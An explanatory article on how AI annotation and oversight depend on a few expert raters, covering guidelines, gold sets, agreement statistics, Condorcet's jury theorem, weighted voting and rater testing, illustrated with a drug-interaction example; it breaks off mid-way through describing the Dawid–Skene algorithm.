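# How annotation and oversight of AI depend on a small number of expert raters

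## What is a label, and where do experts enter its making?

Annotation means attaching judgements to data so that developers can use them to train or test an AI system. Each recorded judgement is a label, such as "correct", "unsafe" or "answer A is better than answer B", and the people who make the judgements are raters (many papers say annotators or labelers). Oversight is the same kind of judging applied to a model in use, where somebody inspects its outputs or actions in order to correct, approve or stop them. Both depend on people who can tell good output from bad. Almost anybody can judge a label for a photograph of a cat, but judging a proof, a contract clause or advice about medicines takes an expert rater, someone who knows the subject well enough to tell a correct output from a plausible wrong one. Such experts are scarce, and *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language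 models, describes clinicians, financial analysts and lawyers as an expensive, slow resource for annotation. This gives developers a reason to use experts at a few points and leave most labels to other people or to software.

### One answer's route through the pipeline

Suppose a man who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he can take diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for his back. The chatbot replies that taking it with food for a few days will do no harm. Both drugs make bleeding more likely, but the reply omits this. Whether the reply is labeled "correct" or "incorrect" in a dataset depends on the annotation pipeline, a sequence of steps that begins before any rater reads it.

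Labeling starts with guidelines, in which someone has to specify whether a missing warning makes an answer wrong or merely incomplete, and which reference work settles how serious a drug interaction is. The choice of reference work alone can determine the label. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, ran 130 hospital prescriptions through three interaction databases in common clinical use. Micromedex graded the interaction between the blood thinner apixaban and diclofenac as major, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. Together, the databases flagged 1,143 different drug pairs across the prescriptions, but all three flagged only 107 of these and gave the same severity grade to 39 of the 107. For dabigatran, another blood thinner, with the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, Micromedex advised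 against the combination and the other two advised no action. The researchers acknowledge that some of the conflict may come from fitting three vocabularies into common categories.

Next a rater reads the question and the reply and records a judgement, which depends a good deal on who the rater is. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three doctors judge answers to 70 real queries that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. More than half of the queries involved drugs whose effects add to or oppose each other. The chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5 in its 2023 versions, so its error rate is out of date, but the differences among the doctors are still instructive. The specialist in clinical pharmacology, with 23 years of experience, found factual errors in 39 of the 70 chatbot answers. A doctor with one year of experience found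 them in 32, and a doctor with four years found them in 23. Because there was only one rater at each level, the study can't separate the effect of seniority from individual habits.

When several raters judge the same item, the team has to turn their labels into one. Aggregation does this by a rule such as majority vote or averaging. If two raters pass the reply about diclofenac and a third, who knows the interaction, fails it, the label by majority vote is "correct", and it doesn't show that the only informed rater objected. The alternative is adjudication, in which the raters discuss the item or a senior expert decides.

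Teams commonly use a gold set, a small collection of items with expert-approved labels, to test raters or an AI judge (a language model that grades outputs in place of a person). *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that the true value behind a label may be unknown or contested, and that researchers then treat the expert's label as if it were the truth.

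Finished labels can be used to train a model or to build a benchmark. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Coyne (2026) describes it in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, raters rank a model's outputs, and developers aggregate the rankings, use them to train a reward model that can score any new output, and then adjust the chatbot to produce more of what scores well. Some later methods skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly. Developers typically repeat the process, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, estimates that doing it well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, often with a data firm as intermediary between the developer and the raters. A benchmark is a fixed test in which each question has a reference answer, which counts as correct when someone grades a new model.

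After release, experts return as overseers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) write in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* that a small number of specialists review AI outputs in that field, and their ratings inform further training, safety filters and deployment decisions. The Hannover centre has long used a similar process for its human-written answers. Doctors and pharmacists draft them, and a senior physician must authorise each one before it goes out.

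### Where a few people fix what counts as correct

The people who write the guidelines and reference answers, build the gold set and adjudicate disputes have most of the control over the result, although most of the labour in this pipeline is reading items and recording labels.

The researchers who built InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, wrote the labelling instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne quotes their unusually frank statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Outsiders can seldom check such instructions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported the raters' level of expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but released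 the guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned any training of the raters for 18.7%, though more raters may have received training that went unreported. Public guidelines often have problems. Thomson cites an analysis of human-evaluation guidelines from major conferences in the field, which found that 77% had at least one of eight recurring flaws, including ambiguous definitions and unaddressed edge cases.

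A reference answer contains any omissions its writer made. A senior colleague had reviewed and passed the Hannover physicians' answers, yet the specialist rater in the study by Krichevsky and colleagues flagged factual errors in 12 of the 70, while the two junior raters flagged 4 and 5. The raters counted some omissions as errors, which inflates the figure, but an omission can matter. One physician's answer did not mention that taking aspirin with tinzaparin, an injected blood thinner, raises the risk of bleeding. If a benchmark had used that answer as its reference, a grader comparing chatbot replies with it would have had no reason to mark down a reply with the same omission.

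A gold set can be much smaller than the set of labels that depends on it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had twelve people build a gold set of 72 annotation tasks from 41 papers, at an estimated cost of €6,300 in staff time. They used it to choose among six language models, and the chosen model then labelled the 2,667 tasks of the main study, about 37 for every task in the gold set. Two raters labelled each gold-set task independently and then discussed their differences, and a third person settled any that remained. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about gaps in research plans, a senior annotator with machine-learning experience settles every disagreement, and those decisions replace the earlier labels. *Thomson* recommends that raters label independently before any discussion and later reconcile only selected items. The order matters because agreement after discussion partly reflects who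 was persuasive.

Suppose the guideline for the chatbot's drug advice uses Lexicomp as its authority and requires no warning for minor interactions, but Micromedex is right about apixaban and diclofenac. Every conscientious rater then passes the reply that omits the bleeding risk. The one pharmacist who objects is marked wrong against the gold set, because its builders labelled it under the same guideline. The reward model learns to score such replies well, and a reviewer who later samples the chatbot's conversations and checks them against that guideline finds nothing wrong. This is a systematic error, meaning one that many raters share, so hiring more raters does not reduce it. A single rater's slip affects one label and has a fair chance of being outvoted. The other three sources of error differ in how far their effects spread. A bad reference answer distorts the grade of every model that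 is asked the question, and a bad gold label can exclude good raters or certify bad ones. A bad adjudication spoils only one item unless that item is later used as gold, as happens in *IdeaAMBIG*.

### Fact, professional judgement and taste

Whether an expert deserves this much say depends on what the label is about. The chatbot in the Hannover study described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. What kind of drug Actrapid is can be checked, and a statement about it is correct if it matches the facts. A rater's opinion is only evidence of whether it does, so one informed rater can be right however many others disagree.

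Trials and case reports constrain judgments about the severity of a drug interaction without always settling them, and a doctor must still weigh the patient's pain against the bleeding risk and choose between monitoring and avoidance. Here "correct" can mean only that a competent practitioner would defend the answer, or that it follows a standard named in advance. Two incompatible answers may both be correct in the first sense. Jafari and colleagues found this kind of disagreement when three certified psychiatrists used a shared rubric (a written list of grading criteria) to rate answers from GPT-5 and three other recent models. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, and the researchers used interviews to trace the differences to separate clinical philosophies.

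Pharmacology can't determine how stern the warning should sound, or how hard a chatbot should press an adult who understands the risk and accepts it. A label on a matter of taste or value is correct only relative to somebody's views, and Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters may have. They may be extending the designers' own preferences to new cases, so the designers can overrule them freely. They may be supplying evidence about what a wider community thinks, so they should resemble that community. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. In the last two roles, a gold set written by experts is inappropriate because there is no expert answer for the raters to match.

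A single reply usually mixes all of this, and the word "harmful" in a guideline can refer to any of it. Coyne mainly recommends splitting the annotation into separate dimensions and choosing raters, checks and aggregation for each. That seems right for the diclofenac reply, because a pharmacologist has a much stronger claim to decide whether the interaction exists than to decide the tone.

### Agreement beyond chance

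Since nobody holds an independent list of true labels, teams mostly check their raters against each other. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, and it can flatter them. Take 100 chatbot outputs and two raters who each pass or fail every one:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
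| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 outputs. But two people who handed out passes at these rates without reading anything would agree nearly as often. Both would pass 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.6%, and both would fail 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.6%, which makes about 78% by luck alone. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960 and which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out alongside its rivals, corrects for this:

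kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If each rater had passed about half of the outputs and they had still agreed on 85% of them, chance agreement would have been about 50% and kappa about 0.70.

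Kappa is low here partly because most outputs were good, and statisticians have proposed alternatives that react less to lopsided labels. But the low figure also reflects a real weakness. Of the 20 outputs that at least one rater failed, the raters agreed on only 5, and the purpose of safety work is usually to find failures. A stronger objection to kappa is that it is unstable with so few failures: if the raters had agreed to fail just one more of the disputed outputs, it would have risen from 0.31 to 0.38. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four real studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive and raw agreement exceeded 85%, but chance-corrected agreement stayed below 0.45.

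That figure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, several kinds of scale and missing labels. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or random error.

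In the Hannover study, agreement among the doctors (alpha) was 0.943 on which of two answers was better, 0.486 on whether an answer contained a factual error, and −0.160 on the quality of the language. The doctors were nearly unanimous in their preferences but differed widely on which answers were false, and a dataset of preferences alone would have hidden that disagreement. They were not supposed to know which answers came from the chatbot, but they recognised them almost every time, so a shared distrust of chatbots could also explain their agreement on preferences.

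Agreement between raters does not show that their labels are correct. Harvey and colleagues stress that raters can agree because they misread the concept in the same way or follow the same faulty instruction. In *Evaluation of the accuracy, consistency, and scientific reliability of AI-powered Chatbots*, a study of dental advice, two evaluators reached a kappa of 0.96, and "correct" meant fully consistent with a written guideline. That kappa is good evidence that both could apply the guideline, but it doesn't show whether the guideline is sound. Similarly, two raters who look up every drug pair in Micromedex will agree perfectly on severity, and so will two who use Lexicomp. But Shareef and colleagues found that, of the 107 pairs flagged by all three databases they compared, Micromedex graded 65 as major and Lexicomp 17. The two teams would therefore disagree on at least 48 pairs, even though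 each team had a kappa of 1.

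## When can many non-experts replace a few experts?

If two raters look up every drug pair in the same database, the second rater adds no information. In other tasks, each extra rater makes the combined label more trustworthy, and a large enough group of ordinary people can do better than a specialist. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the conditions for this in 1785. His jury theorem applies to any vote between a right answer and a wrong one, including a vote on whether a chatbot's reply is correct.

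### The jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of raters vote "correct" or "incorrect" on a reply and the majority decides. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if two conditions hold. Each rater must be right more than half of the time, and the raters must be independent, meaning that one rater's mistake on an item doesn't make another rater more likely to get it wrong. The simplest version also assumes that all raters are equally accurate.

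Adding two raters to an odd-numbered group can change the majority label only if a single vote separates the two sides. Suppose that all the earlier votes cancel out except the last one, and that each rater is right 60% of the time. The chance that the last rater was wrong and both new raters are right, which corrects the label, is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 14.4%. The chance that the last rater was right and both new raters are wrong, which makes a correct label wrong, is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 9.6%. The new raters therefore improve the group's accuracy. The same is true whenever raters are right more than half the time, and the effect reverses when they are right less than half the time.

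| Independent raters | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

It takes more than 60 raters who are each right 60% of the time for their majority to be as reliable as one expert who is right 95% of the time. Few annotation projects collect more than a handful of labels per item. Raters who lack the relevant knowledge can even do worse than a coin toss, like those in the right-hand column who are right 40% of the time, because they choose what sounds right instead of guessing at random, and a wrong answer like "take it with food for a few days" sounds right.

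### Errors with a common cause

Hiding raters' labels from each other prevents copying, but it doesn't by itself make their judgments independent. The raters still read the same reply under the same guideline, and they probably learned what they know about painkillers from similar sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such shared influences common causes and notes that they usually make errors correlated, because if one voter is wrong, misleading evidence is a likely reason, and the others have seen the same evidence.

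Suppose, for example, that 75 of 100 replies are straightforward and 25 are misleading, and that each rater judges the straightforward ones correctly 70% of the time and the misleading ones 30% of the time. A rater's overall accuracy is still 60%, as in the table. But a majority vote of 101 raters will be right on almost all of the straightforward replies and wrong on almost all of the misleading ones, so about 75% of the labels will be correct instead of 98%. Adding another thousand raters would not improve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result that, as the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth (plus half the probability that they favour neither side). Counting the votes doesn't help to find the wrong labels either, because the raters split about 70 to 30 on both kinds of reply.

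The loss can also be expressed as an equivalent number of independent raters. If the correctness of any two raters has correlation ρ, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. In the example ρ is 0.125, so the 101 raters are equivalent to between seven and eight independent ones, and adding more raters cannot raise that number above eight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) likewise notes that when votes are highly correlated, adding voters who will all vote the same way helps little.

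Shared errors can even make a vote worse than a single rater, as *Bridging Dependence* (2026) mentions in its review of the assumptions behind Condorcet's theorem. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on 55 replies and 17% of the time on the other 45. One rater gets about 60 of the 100 right on average, while a majority vote among many raters gets 55. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes independence as perhaps the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to relax and arguably the most consequential in practice. That seems right for annotation, because a team can measure a rater's average accuracy with a modest gold set but can't identify the items that mislead all its raters without someone who judges those items correctly.

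### How much one expert's vote should count

Majority voting also wastes expertise, because less accurate raters can outvote an expert. If an expert who is right 95% of the time votes with two raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only about 82% of the time, even if all three err independently. How accuracy is distributed among raters can matter more than its average. *More, better or different?* (2024) takes an example from a 1956 theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Among three-member juries with an average accuracy of 70%, the best has two members who are always right and one who is right 10% of the time. Its majority is always right, while a jury whose members are each right 70% of the time reaches a correct majority only 78% of the time.

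The remedy is to weight the votes, and a result credited to the economists Nitzan and Paroush gives the best weights for independent voters. Suppose that before anyone votes, "correct" and "incorrect" are equally likely. The expert then votes "incorrect". Someone who is right 95% of the time is 0.95/0.05, or 19, times as likely to cast that vote if the reply is in fact incorrect as if it is correct. For a rater who is right 60% of the time the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When raters err independently these ratios multiply. Seven non-experts who all vote "correct" reach 1.5⁷, or about 17, which is less than the expert's 19, and eight reach about 26. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so that each vote has a weight that can be summed:

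weight = log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, the expert's vote has a weight of 2.94 and each non-expert's vote has a weight of 0.41, so it takes eight unanimous non-experts to outvote the expert. Even then, the odds that the eight are right are only about 1.35 to 1. A rater who is right half of the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so a "correct" vote from this rater counts towards "incorrect".

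Weighting votes makes majority voting much less likely to fail when raters differ in accuracy. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* finds that, without assuming voters are competent, an unweighted majority is highly unlikely to behave as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Weighting votes by competence, even imperfectly, restores the result.

The formula requires an estimate of each rater's accuracy, p. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, estimated it by comparing crowd workers' answers with a small set of expert labels. They used a fuller version of the formula that allows a worker to be better at recognising one answer than the other. On two tasks, this raised accuracy over plain majority voting by 4.0 and 3.4 percentage points. Other methods estimate accuracy solely from the pattern of agreement among raters. When a team uses expert labels,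 the experts have less to label, but their labels still determine how much each rater's vote counts.

The weights also assume that raters make errors independently, and they can be badly wrong when raters share errors. On one of the misleading replies above, the 101 raters might split 71 to 30 in favour of the wrong label. If each rater is assumed to be 60% accurate, the formula turns that margin of 41 votes into odds of more than 16 million to one in favour of the wrong label. Adding the expert's dissent reduces those odds to about 870,000 to one. A team that suspects shared errors should cap the crowd's total weight or let the expert decide.

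### How a minority's answer can be recovered

The size of a majority doesn't show whether the majority is misled, so correcting it requires more information from the raters. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

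The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. A minority knows that the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everybody to agree with them, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered because they know their information is uncommon. Both groups therefore predict a high share of "yes" answers. The actual share is lower than predicted, so the method selects "no".

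Asking people how confident they are doesn't do the same job. Prelec and colleagues prove this by constructing two questions on which ideally rational voters would produce identical votes and identical confidence, although the right answers differ. The averages in the fourth row follow from their model:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
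|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. In the model, each voter knows what share of people would vote yes if the answer were yes and what share would vote yes if it were no, but not which answer is correct. The voters' predictions therefore fall between those two shares, and the correct answer gets more votes than predicted.

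Across 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The art prices show why a majority of experts can also be wrong. Gallery professionals know that most works sell for under $30,000, and they rely on that fact when unsure. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted the same background knowledge once for every voter. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

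However, the method works only if some raters already have the decisive information. Raters also need a realistic idea of how others will answer, and the informed ones in particular must realise that most people don't know what they know. A pharmacist can probably do this for a drug interaction. Raters who find the prediction too hard tend to guess an even split, which does little harm but moves the result closer to an ordinary majority vote. This may have happened with the general-knowledge questions, the only ones that Prelec and colleagues gave to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most predictions on those questions were between 40% and 60%, and the method removed only 14% of the errors.

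Having too few raters is another obstacle in annotation. The proof assumes an unlimited group, and the smallest group in the experiments had about a dozen people, many more than the three who might rate each item in a pipeline. Raters could also manipulate the outcome by deliberately understating their predictions for the answer they favour, although a suitable payment scheme can discourage this. Ranking model outputs is harder still, because five outputs can be ranked in 120 ways and nobody can predict how votes will spread over all of them. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) adapts the method so that people need to give only partial votes and predictions.

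### Where crowds have matched experts

The best-known evidence for crowds comes from 2008, when Snow and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers a total of $25.82 for 21,690 labels on five language tasks that already had expert labels. Ten workers labeled each item. They rated the emotions in headlines and the similarity of words, decided whether one sentence follows from another and which of two events came first, and identified the sense of the word "president" in a paragraph. The researchers chose tasks they thought were natural and learnable for non-experts, so the results don't carry over to specialist material.

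On the headlines, a single expert agreed with the other experts more closely than a single worker did, but averaging several workers' ratings closed the gap. Matching an expert took four workers on average, though it took only two for anger and nine for surprise, and for fear even ten were not quite enough. In the "president" task, the majority vote differed from the expert label on one of 177 items. An expert had marked the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed. The jury theorem implies that a majority vote will tend to correct such errors when every rater is competent.

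Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested a harder judgement in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* They had crowd workers decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants, which requires telling hostility towards a group from criticism of a policy. In a first trial with a single yes-or-no question, ten workers barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.175). The researchers then split the question in two, asking first whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrays them negatively. They recruited eight new workers and dropped two after a qualification test. The remaining six had an average pairwise kappa of 0.47, which is still only moderate agreement.

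An expert who could not see the crowd's labels then relabelled 120 of the comments and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, a kappa of 0.73. The expert's kappa with individual workers averaged 0.65, so voting brought the labels closer to the expert's judgement. One likely reason is that the workers erred in different directions. In the main round, one worker marked 37% of comments as hostile, while three others marked only 16% or 17%. Voting can cancel differences like these but not a leaning that all six workers share, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not screen the workers for political orientation.

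On the same 120 comments, the errors of Qwen3.5, an AI model, mostly leaned one way. The expert agreed with only 75.8% of its labels, and in 26 of the 29 disagreements the model labelled a comment hostile when the expert did not. Having the model label the comments many times would presumably repeat most of those errors.

This is good evidence that six people can replace an expert on such a task, but it comes from one expert and a small sample. The crowd was also cheap, at about eight cents a label. The expert and the majority differed on 14 comments, 11 of which were among the 39 where the workers were split. On the 81 comments where the workers were unanimous, the expert agreed with them 96.3% of the time.

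### Where they have not

GPQA, a benchmark that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, shows the opposite situation. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that a search engine would not help much. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% on a more lenient count. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes per question on average and being free to search the web. Guessing would give 25%. The benchmark is now dated as a measure of AI, because later models do much better than the 39% GPT-4 scored on its hardest subset at release, but the comparison between people is still useful.

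These figures are for individuals, and a group whose members each score 34% on four-option questions could score higher by voting. If non-experts chose the right option 34% of the time on every question and divided the rest equally, each wrong option would get 22%, and the right one would be the most popular in a large enough independent group. With three raters, however, the most popular option would be right only about 37% of the time, if ties are broken at random. The equal division is also doubtful, because a non-expert who reasons carefully from incomplete knowledge is likely to arrive at a plausible wrong option, and others may arrive at the same one. The hardest subset consists of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Because the questions were selected this way, the subset can't show how common such questions are elsewhere, but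 it shows that they exist in some number and that specialists can agree on them.

These cases differ in whether an ordinary rater can recognise the right answer from the item and the guideline. Anyone who reads English fluently can tell which of two events in a sentence came first. The two questions gave the workers labelling TikTok comments much of what they had lacked, but half an hour of searching did not do the same for non-experts answering GPQA questions. When raters have or can get the knowledge they need, their mistakes come mostly from carelessness or personal leanings, which vary from rater to rater, so voting removes many of them. Raters without that knowledge fall back on the same plausible impression, so the majority vote matches it even when it is wrong.

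Whether non-experts can replace experts depends more on the item than on the subject. A non-expert with a reference book can look up that Actrapid is an insulin, so a crowd could have been relied on to catch the chatbot's error in calling it a painkiller. The reply about apixaban and diclofenac is harder to judge, because nothing in it prompts a rater to look for an interaction. A project that mixes the two kinds of item may report good average accuracy for its crowd even if the crowd mislabels nearly every reply of the second kind.

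The TikTok results suggest that teams could save expert time by sending experts only the items on which the crowd is split. This is safe only if the crowd's unanimous labels are sound, so an expert should first check a sample of them. Hakimi and colleagues' expert disagreed with 3 of 81 unanimous labels. On misleading items, the errors would be among the unanimous labels, so a pharmacist who was sent only the disputed replies would never see the one about diclofenac.

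## How are raters qualified, and does it select people who judge correctly?

A team that wants a pharmacist to check labels from crowd workers needs one who would notice the interaction between apixaban and diclofenac. It can rarely watch candidates work before choosing one, so it relies on their qualifications, an interview, a test, or how often they agree with people it already trusts. All of these methods can reject good raters and admit poor ones.

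### Credentials and interviews

The easiest evidence to collect is what applicants say about themselves. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tested this evidence on a linguistic task. Seventy-three people read Reddit comments and decided whether the word "they" meant a group, nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person. Hartmann recruited 66 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Of these, 41 had declared skills in "English language" and 25 were not linguists. The other seven participants were local students whom Hartmann chose because they had done well in linguistics classes.

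The self-declared experts were right on 68.5% of items, the non-experts on 69.0% and the students on 80.8%. Ticking a box on a profile therefore did not predict accuracy in this task. Hartmann suspects that people did not read Prolific's category "English language" as meaning linguistics, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on the box than against the value of linguistic training. The students' higher score is only suggestive, because there were seven of them and the difference from the Prolific workers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English.

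Firms that supply expert raters to AI developers interview applicants as well as reading their profiles. One of the largest is Mercor, which hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. An AI system conducts Mercor's first video interview, and the company says a small percentage of applicants must also share their screens to show their work. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported in 2026 that interviews at Mercor and similar firms assess both technical depth and speech, including filler words and words per minute. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. Bianet found people with doctorates complaining online that they could see no pattern in who was hired.

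The acceptance rate is the company's own figure, and it mainly shows how many people apply for each place. The interview selects accurate raters only to the extent that interview scores correlate with accuracy in judging, and neither report has a figure for that correlation. Suppose that interview scores and accuracy both follow a bell curve among applicants. The top 2% in the interview then score on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is 0.5, their average accuracy is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is a strong result. If it is 0.2, their average accuracy is about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, a level that roughly three in ten applicants exceed. Scoring people on fluent speech could well lower the correlation, since nearly all the students in Hartmann's most accurate group spoke English as a second language.

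### Tests against the researchers' answers

A test measures raters' judgement directly if someone has the right answers. Two OpenAI projects used such tests in the early years of training on human feedback. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They wanted people who could recognise potentially harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. They looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels and a score of 6 out of 7 for sample answers that the candidates wrote, but treated both thresholds as flexible.

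For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without testing them. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%, so the test had not produced a more uniform group. The high agreement among the raters is therefore no evidence that the screening worked. The test may still have been useful, because raters can agree and be wrong, and it partly measured how well they spotted harmful content. On questions of taste, testing raters for agreement with the researchers also selects people who share the researchers' taste.

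Raters can be tested more reliably in mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on individual steps in AI-written solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers first marked which steps in a set of control solutions a rater could reasonably call wrong. Before the main phase, candidates labelled 30 of these solutions, and the researchers admitted only those who agreed with their labels at least 75% of the time. They then mixed 10 to 20 new control problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling, without telling raters which they were. They used the results to remove raters whose quality had slipped too far and to prepare teaching material on common mistakes.

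### How much a short test can tell

Suppose that a gold test has 20 questions and a pass mark of 16. A rater who is right with probability p on each question passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. A rater who is right 70% of the time should fail a test with an 80% pass mark, but gets through about 24% of the time. One who is right 85% of the time should pass, but fails about 17% of the time. The second row of the table applies the same sum to a test like the one for PRM800K, on the assumption that each question is simply right or wrong.

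| Test | 70% accurate rater passes | 85% accurate rater fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, pass mark 16 | 24% | 17% |
| 30 questions, pass mark 23 | 28% | 7% |
| 100 questions, pass mark 80 | 2% | 7% |

The outcome also depends on who applies. If 80 of 100 applicants are 70% accurate and the other 20 are 85% accurate, about 19 of the weaker group and 17 of the stronger group pass the 20-question test. More than half of those admitted are then below the standard the test was meant to enforce. A firm that attracts many unqualified applicants therefore needs a longer test than one that recruits from a hospital pharmacy.

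Hidden control questions make the test longer with little extra work, since raters answer them while they work. But who stays depends heavily on how the team uses the results. If it gives a 20-question test every month and dismisses anyone who scores below 16, a rater with 85% accuracy has only a 39% chance of keeping the job for five months. If it instead scores all 100 answers together after five months, using the same 80% standard, that rater has a 93% chance of staying, and hardly any of the weaker raters stay.

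None of this helps if the test questions are unlike the work. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of straightforward replies but only 20% of misleading ones, like the advice about diclofenac. If a quarter of the project's replies are misleading, this rater is right about 76% of the time overall. The rater will pass a 20-question test more than 99% of the time if all the replies in it are straightforward, but 42% of the time if five are misleading. Teams can easily end up with a test of only straightforward replies, because it is natural for a gold set's builders to keep the items they agree on without discussion. Because the questions need to resemble the work, a pass in one subject is also weak evidence about another, which matters where raters are not allowed to skip unfamiliar tasks.

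### When the gold answer is wrong

A rater with 85% accuracy has a 17% chance of failing if all 20 gold answers are right. If two of them are wrong and every question has two possible answers, the rater matches a wrong gold answer only by making a mistake, and the chance of failing rises to 45%. If five are wrong, even a rater who is always right scores 15 and fails.

Errors in the gold set also favour people who make the same errors. A second rater might be right 85% of the time on the 18 sound questions but share the builders' false belief about the other two. This rater is less accurate than the first but passes 88% of the time, compared with 55% for the first. If the builders mistakenly thought the apixaban interaction was minor, their test would tend to admit people who think so too, and the project's agreement figures would look better as a result.

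Hartmann's study had a milder case. The instructions classed words such as "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants labelled them generic. Their comments showed that they did so because another part of the instructions suggested that statements about all members of a category were generic. Hartmann and a colleague had agreed well on the labels (kappa 0.83), but Hartmann concluded that the scheme was inconsistent and revised it for future work. Only three items were affected, and accepting "generic" on them raised the average of a selected group of 20 participants from 78.5% to 79.7%. On a short test with a fixed pass mark, three such items could change who passes.

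Hartmann found the problem because participants could explain their choices. A pipeline that records only whether a rater matched the gold answer would have given these participants slightly lower scores. An easy safeguard is to have an expert re-examine any gold item that otherwise high-scoring raters often miss, though this will not find an error that nearly all the raters share.

### Estimating accuracy without gold answers

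A team with no gold set can learn about its raters from the pattern of their labels. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene algorithm of 1979, which *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) uses as a baseline. It needs several labels per item and alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each rater's errors.

Suppose that three raters label 100 replies, half of which are correct. Raters A and B are each right 90% of the time and C is right 60% of the time, but the team doesn't know this. If they err independently, the labels should look like this:

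| Who disagrees with the other two | Replies | Final probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 49 | 99% |
| Only C | 33 | 98% |
| Only A | 9 | 60% |
| Only B | 9 | 60% |

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. It takes the majority label on each reply as a first guess at the truth.
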